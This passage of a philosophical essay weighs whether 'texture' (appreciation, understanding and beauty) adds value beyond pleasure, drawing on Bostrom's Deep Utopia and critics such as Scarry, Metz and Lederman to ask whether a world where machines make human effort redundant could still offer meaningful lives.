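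Crisp considers a reader who appreciates Jane Austen's syntax without enjoying it. He argues that appreciation without pleasure is worth nothing to the reader, and draws the hedonist conclusion that pleasure is what matters. That conclusion does not follow, because pleasure could be necessary for the value without being its only source. Kraut compares pleasure to spices in cooking. Even if every good dinner needed spices, it would be a mistake to think that only the spices made it good.

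Moore's principle of organic unities explains how this is possible. An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore's main example is the appreciation of beauty. He thought that a beautiful thing has very little value if nobody perceives it, and that the appropriate emotion has little or none by itself, but that perceiving the beauty with that emotion is among the best things there are. If texture and pleasure combine in this way, texture could be worthless in Koharu's case and valuable in a happier taster's.

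Shepherd, unlike Moore, thinks an emotion can matter even without a suitable object. He imagines a parent on a business trip who wrongly believes for several days that their child has died. Those days are among the worst of the parent's life, even though there is no death to grieve. Good feelings can also matter without a suitable object, as when someone stays cheerful in a violent and corrupt city. Shepherd seems right, so a defender of texture who adopts Moore's principle should not also adopt his low opinion of pleasure.

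Shepherd thinks most experiences are "thick", meaning they combine feeling with descriptive content, and that their value depends on both. He cites the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's account of the first five hours or so after his release from prison. Kriegel felt nobody could tell him what to do. He was extraordinarily calm, and his gaze settled forty to sixty yards ahead instead of the usual five to twenty-five. Shepherd thinks it almost absurd to explain the value of those hours only by how good they felt. He admits that this makes hedonism an incomplete account of value in experience but does not prove it false.

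Van der Deijl combines these ideas in a theory of well-being. Up to a certain level, only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. Above that level, novelty, self-understanding, beauty and compassion add more and more value, but only to experiences that contain some pleasure. On this theory, Porky and the oyster can have lives worth living, but not great ones. Van der Deijl leaves the level vague and the list of goods open, so the theory outlines how to assess a life but can't be used to calculate its value.

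### Adding or multiplying

A made-up example, not taken from any of these philosophers, shows how much depends on the way texture and pleasure combine. Life A has 10 units of pleasure and no texture. Life B has 8 units of pleasure and 3 of texture. Life C has no pleasure and 3 units of texture. Under hedonism, a life's value is its pleasure alone. Under a sum view, it is pleasure plus texture. Under an amplifier view, it is pleasure × (1 + texture/10), so each unit of texture adds 10% to the value of the pleasure.

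| Life | Pleasure | Texture | Hedonism | Sum | Amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 10.4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Life A is better according to hedonism, and life B is better according to the sum and the amplifier. The equal-pleasure argument, if it succeeds, rules out hedonism but doesn't show which of the other two views is right. We can use life C to decide between them because it extends Koharu's situation to a whole life. Anyone who agrees with Shepherd that Koharu's tasting is worth nothing to her should reject the sum.

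The additive and amplifier views also give different results for grief. If a grieving person has −10 units of pleasure and 3 of texture, adding them gives −7, so a detailed awareness of the loss makes the experience less bad. On the amplifier view the total is −13, so that awareness makes the experience worse. Shepherd's remarks again favour the amplifier view, because he thinks the raw feeling of grief, without awareness of who has died, would be far less bad than real grief. Kraut, who thinks sadness can deepen a life when it forms part of a larger whole, might object.

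The difference grows when pleasure is very large. If pleasure rises to 1,000 and texture stays at 3, texture adds 0.3% under the sum, for a total of 1,003, and 30% under the amplifier, for a total of 1,300. It would be worth giving up at most 3 units of pleasure to keep the texture under the sum, and about 230 under the amplifier. The units are arbitrary, and if texture could grow a hundredfold along with pleasure, it would add 30% to the sum too. But if pleasure can increase much further than texture can, texture is almost irrelevant to a very happy person under the sum, while under the amplifier it is as important to them as to anyone else.

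## What texture can and cannot do for life in a solved world

How much texture a solved world could contain depends on what limits it now, and Bostrom thinks the main limit is our ability to notice things. SoBrief's summary of *Deep Utopia* quotes his comparison with neutrinos, particles that constantly pass through our bodies unfelt. Beautiful things may pass us by in the same way because our minds are too coarse to register them. He writes that anyone who wants a more beautiful world should therefore worry less about producing sculptures and poems and more about "an increased capacity for aesthetic appreciation".

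A tone-deaf person gains nothing from a second concert hall, but a better ear would improve every concert they go to. Supply also matters for most people today, since many who would love opera can't afford a ticket. A solved world would remove that shortage, because machines could make art faster than anyone could look at it. The ability to appreciate it would then be scarce.

Bostrom had this idea long before the book. In "Letter from Utopia", from about 2006, his future correspondent tells readers to thank their ears for music, not the lyre, and asks what other harmonies they "lack the ears to hear". The letter calls for three transformations: securing life against ageing and disease, expanding cognition, and elevating well-being. The last two correspond roughly to texture and pleasure. The letter puts music, humour, mathematics and even gossip under cognition, as special faculties that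 a brain could have more of, and pleasure under well-being.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, imagines how the change would feel. At first you hear layers of structure in music you had always missed, and you get more out of Proust. By your 170th birthday you have invented new art forms to suit your new senses, and you listen to music "that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak", the bland background music that shops play.

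The early part of this story is easy to believe because people who study music already report something like it. The later part is an extrapolation. Bostrom admits that such a life becomes increasingly hard for us to imagine, and if the new music is as far beyond us as he suggests, nobody can yet judge whether it is any good.

### Whether Mozart would turn into Muzak

Elaine Scarry's *Beauty* (2022) is a conversation between Scarry, a literary scholar, and the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who finds the forecast off-putting because he doesn't see why anyone would want the things we treasure to lose their value. He thinks the forecast makes sense only if beauty is comparative, as size is. An elephant is large only compared with smaller things, and is small next to a mountain. If beauty worked like that, Mozart's music would stop being beautiful once something better came along.

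Hauskeller denies that beauty works like that and argues that it has no degrees. When a melody absorbs us, he says, everything else fades into the background, and nothing could improve on it while that lasts.

This describes absorption well, but it goes too far as a theory of beauty. Composers revise passages to make them more beautiful, and they sometimes succeed. After hearing two sonatas, a listener can prefer one and still find both beautiful.

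Scarry has a better reply, because it works even if beauty has degrees. She accuses Bostrom of treating beauty as "a drawer of finite dimensions", in which adding a new item means removing an old one. Readers did not stop revering Sappho when Keats appeared some 25 centuries later. She expects sharper senses to make Mozart more enjoyable, since his music already stretches our powers of perception. She also compares learning to see beauty, which lets people find it in more places, to learning to see colour. Small children need years to tell black, white, red and green apart reliably, while the average adult can distinguish about 26,000 colours.

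Bostrom's words mostly fit this reply. His analogy implies that the new music is far better than Mozart, but Mozart could still sound as good as ever. His enhanced reader still finds gossip magazines amusing, though in a different way. However, the essay's epigraph is Berkeley's remark that anyone who had been an angel for an hour would return to this world with loathing, and Hauskeller could fairly ask why Bostrom chose it.

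The answer probably depends on the music. Someone with a better ear hears more in Mozart because the music has more in it to hear, but would only exhaust an advertising jingle sooner, since it has no hidden layers. People who learn about wine sometimes stop enjoying the cheap bottles they used to like. People in a plastic utopia might lose some simple pleasures in the same way, unless they chose to turn their sensitivity down for an evening.

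People are more likely to give up old favourites because they spend their time on other things than because they come to despise them. Bostrom's enhanced person gives up four hours of television a day and stops spending weekends in the pub discussing football with old friends, preferring new friends with weightier interests. Mozart's music could be neglected in the same way while remaining perfectly good, though neglecting old friends is more objectionable than neglecting music.

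### Running out of art

Even someone very good at appreciating experiences might run out of interesting ones in a very long life. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom predicts that objective interestingness will peak around the arrival of superintelligence and stay extraordinarily high for perhaps a decade. It would then fall below the level of history's more stagnant periods, because people or machines would already have made the most important discoveries. Individuals face a similar decline. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Bostrom concedes that his lectures will probably interest his students less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one.

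One of Bostrom's answers is that when people run out of art, they could adjust their standards of interest slightly and start to care about smaller differences. A made-up example shows how much this could add. If each note can be any of the 12 pitches in an octave, there are about 8.9 trillion possible 12-note tunes. Suppose one in a million is worth hearing and each lasts ten seconds. A listener would get through all the good ones in less than three years. If she learned to hear quarter-tones, she would have 24 pitches and 4,096 times as many tunes. With the same proportion of good ones, they would last her more than 11,000 years.

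The assumption that the proportion stays the same is generous. Many of the new tunes would differ from an old one by a quarter-tone here or there, and she might hear the difference without caring about it. So finer discrimination reliably produces new textures, but it preserves interestingness only if the differences matter. Deciding to find them fascinating is not enough, because by that standard Peer's endless carving would be interesting too.

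Bostrom's second answer is that some pleasures, such as a cup of tea, are "quite renewable", even if a few decades of study might use up the interest one person can get from Shakespeare. He imagines someone who has drunk a little over two cups a day since birth, and suggests that their 162,330th, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. This protects enjoyment and the modest sensory texture of tea, but not interestingness, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that it does.

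Richer textures are partly renewable too. In a plastic utopia, a listener whose attention has worn out after a thousand hearings of a Beethoven quartet could restore that attention. Understanding is less renewable, because a mathematician can grasp a proof for the first time only once, though she can go back and contemplate it for as long as she likes. Admiring goodness would also be harder, because courage and sacrifice usually require danger or need, and a solved world would offer few new examples. Its inhabitants might have to make do with history and everyday kindness.

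Bostrom's third answer is that a life without further growth could resemble a living kaleidoscope, which produces endless new patterns from fixed rules. Life would stay the same at one level but never stop varying at others. If that is right, such a life would keep both its texture and its interestingness. But most people put a kaleidoscope down after a few minutes, because they soon stop caring which pattern comes next. So the comparison shows that novelty could continue forever, but not that anyone would still find it interesting.

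His fourth answer to Bi was to ration discovery. If lives become extremely long, ignorance might become scarce, and people could save some of it for a special occasion, like a good bottle of champagne. This helps only with interestingness, and it temporarily reduces texture somewhat. Someone who leaves a great theorem unread for 300 years has something to look forward to, but she doesn't understand the theorem in the meantime.

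### When appreciation starts to count as cheating

So a solved world could probably keep people supplied with texture, even if interestingness declined, but it is much less clear that this would make their lives meaningful. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, finds in the book a series of increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating, and appreciation comes early in the series. It satisfies people who object only to wireheading, which means stimulating the brain directly to produce bliss. They could acquire the discernment of the literary critic Harold Bloom and spend eternity reading great books. They could also contemplate the truths of science, although nobody would want their help finding more, since the remaining discoveries might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way.

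Alexander thinks this is a respectable life because plenty of scholars already live that way and nobody considers their lives meaningless. But Bloom also taught for decades and wrote dozens of books, so the comparison makes a life of mere appreciation look better than it should. A scholar who read everything, wrote nothing and never taught would be a closer match, and people would disagree about how meaningful that life was. Scholars may also be biased judges. Bostrom told Bi that he finds it a little funny when philosophers ask what the highest human life is and conclude that it is the philosopher's, though he added that they might be right.

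Alexander answers critics who still object by noting that nobody accuses a stereotypical British aristocrat of wireheading when he reads the paper, drinks tea, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with Jane Austen.

Appreciation is no longer enough once the critic asks for drama and the possibility of failure. It is hard to fail at enjoying a sunset the way a climber can fail on Everest. Someone can fail to understand a proof, but a plastic utopia would offer an upgrade that fixed the problem. More texture would not help here. Alexander reports that Bostrom turns at this point to games and then to purposes that come from other people.

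Alexander also proposes testing whether he could write a story set in deep utopia about people whose lives readers would recognize as happy and meaningful. He isn't sure he could. A life of contemplation would be especially hard to write about, since stories usually need something to go wrong. Many good marriages would make dull novels for the same reason, so failing this test is weak evidence that a life lacks meaning.

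### Loving the good without producing it

Some critics think drama isn't enough and that people need to make a difference. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz defends a version of this view in *Meaning in Life*, and The Spectator Australia notes that Bostrom examines the subject mostly through that book. As Hammerton explains it, one of Metz's requirements for a meaningful life is an orientation towards the good that produces value in the world. A woman who loves justice but never acts on it has the orientation but doesn't produce the value, and everyone would be in her position if machines made all human effort redundant.

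Bostrom accepts that deep utopia would fail Metz's requirement and asks why the orientation isn't enough. People could still be virtuous, and love and appreciate the good around them. They would have more opportunity to do so than we do, because there would be more good to love. He then develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which allows a life to become meaningful in this way without producing anything good.

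His question has some force. We think less of the woman who does nothing about justice partly because her inaction suggests that she doesn't love it very much. In a just world she would have nothing to do, so her inaction wouldn't suggest that. A bedridden grandmother who can no longer help her family, but delights in hearing how they are, doesn't seem to lead a meaningless life either. Metz's defenders could reply that her life gets its meaning from the decades she spent bringing them up, whereas a utopian who had never helped anyone would have only the delight.

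Even if Bostrom is right, texture provides only part of what he needs. Loving the good is a lasting trait that persists even in sleep, while texture exists only during an experience. Love of the good also requires something good to love, whereas an illusion could produce the texture of admiration.

As a fallback, Bostrom suggests that even if utopian lives did have less meaning, their pleasure and beauty might make up for it. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh such different values against one another, which Bostrom doesn't provide. The result does depend on the account. If meaning is one good among several and the goods simply add up, enough texture could outweigh the loss of meaning, but if a life without meaning can never be more than modestly good, no amount of beauty would be enough.

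People can still make some comparisons without a theory. Nobody wants to bring back smallpox to give doctors a stronger sense of purpose. But that judgment supports the solved world as a whole, including its lack of disease and poverty, and is little evidence about texture. To find out whether texture compensates for lost meaning, we would need to compare two equally healthy and happy worlds, one with superb art and little purpose, the other with ordinary art and plenty of purpose. It is much less obvious which of those is better, and Hammerton's objection holds for that comparison.

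### Whether meaning depends on work

Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom's thought experiment overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and the meaning and values of human life. This criticism is unfair, because the book is about what happens when human effort becomes unnecessary. But if the tie is intrinsic, beauty could not replace work. If people find meaning in work only because their culture taught them to, another culture could teach them to find it elsewhere. Bostrom points out that retired people and children already live without jobs, and nobody considers them failures.

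The young Karl Marx gave a reason to think the tie is intrinsic. According to the philosopher Harvey Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Marx thought that people come to recognize themselves in one another, and so fully realize their nature, by producing things that others need. Lederman agrees that meeting other people's needs is good in itself and that its end would be a real loss. But he thinks family, friendship and new works of art could more than compensate, and he warns against confusing two philosophers' upbringing with fundamental human values. He also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's suffering because you can no longer be a hero.

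He also thinks pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a viral post called "Lying Flat is Justice". He had quit his job, cycled to Tibet and back, and settled into reading philosophy and contemplating the world. Luo evidently preferred contemplation to the factory, but his choice doesn't show whether a nurse who loves nursing, the kind of person Marx's argument is about, should prefer it too.

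### Understanding what machines discovered

Lederman's own fear is that machines will leave nothing for people to discover. He grew up thinking of scientists as heroes. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he saw Roald Amundsen's flag and knew he had come second. Similarly, a person can't be the first to discover an idea if a machine has already found it.

But Lederman came to think that a discovery is valuable because of what it brings about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem, and not because the discoverer was first. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because he would still have saved many lives.

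In a solved world, the practical problems would be gone, but understanding, one of Bostrom's three examples of texture, would remain. Lederman thinks that understanding some truths, perhaps about mathematics or the nature of our existence, is good in itself, even if a machine discovered them first. Some of the joy of discovery could remain too. A student who works out a centuries-old theorem without looking up the proof can have much the same experience as the mathematician who first proved it.

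Lederman finds little consolation in this. He was trained to produce knowledge, not merely acquire it, and he sympathizes with Lee Sedol, the Go champion, who said that losing to AI "meant my entire world was collapsing". He doesn't conclude that the world would be worse overall. He compares his grief with the loss of the local dialects of Val Camonica, an Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. Young people there no longer speak the dialects, which have separate words for chestnuts boiled, dried and cooked into porridge. Even the old people who miss that way of life don't want to go back fifty years, when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Future generations who never expected to discover anything might not feel his loss.

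So understanding could replace much of what made discovery worthwhile, but it couldn't replace priority or the sense of having contributed. Lederman also fears that he wouldn't understand what the machines were doing. He now feels part of humanity's effort to advance knowledge because he can follow enough of it, but a superintelligence's work might be as incomprehensible to him as ours is to a cockroach. Bostrom would suggest enlarging the mind until it could follow. Without that, people would still have the truths an ordinary human brain can grasp, which Bostrom suspects may be in limited supply.
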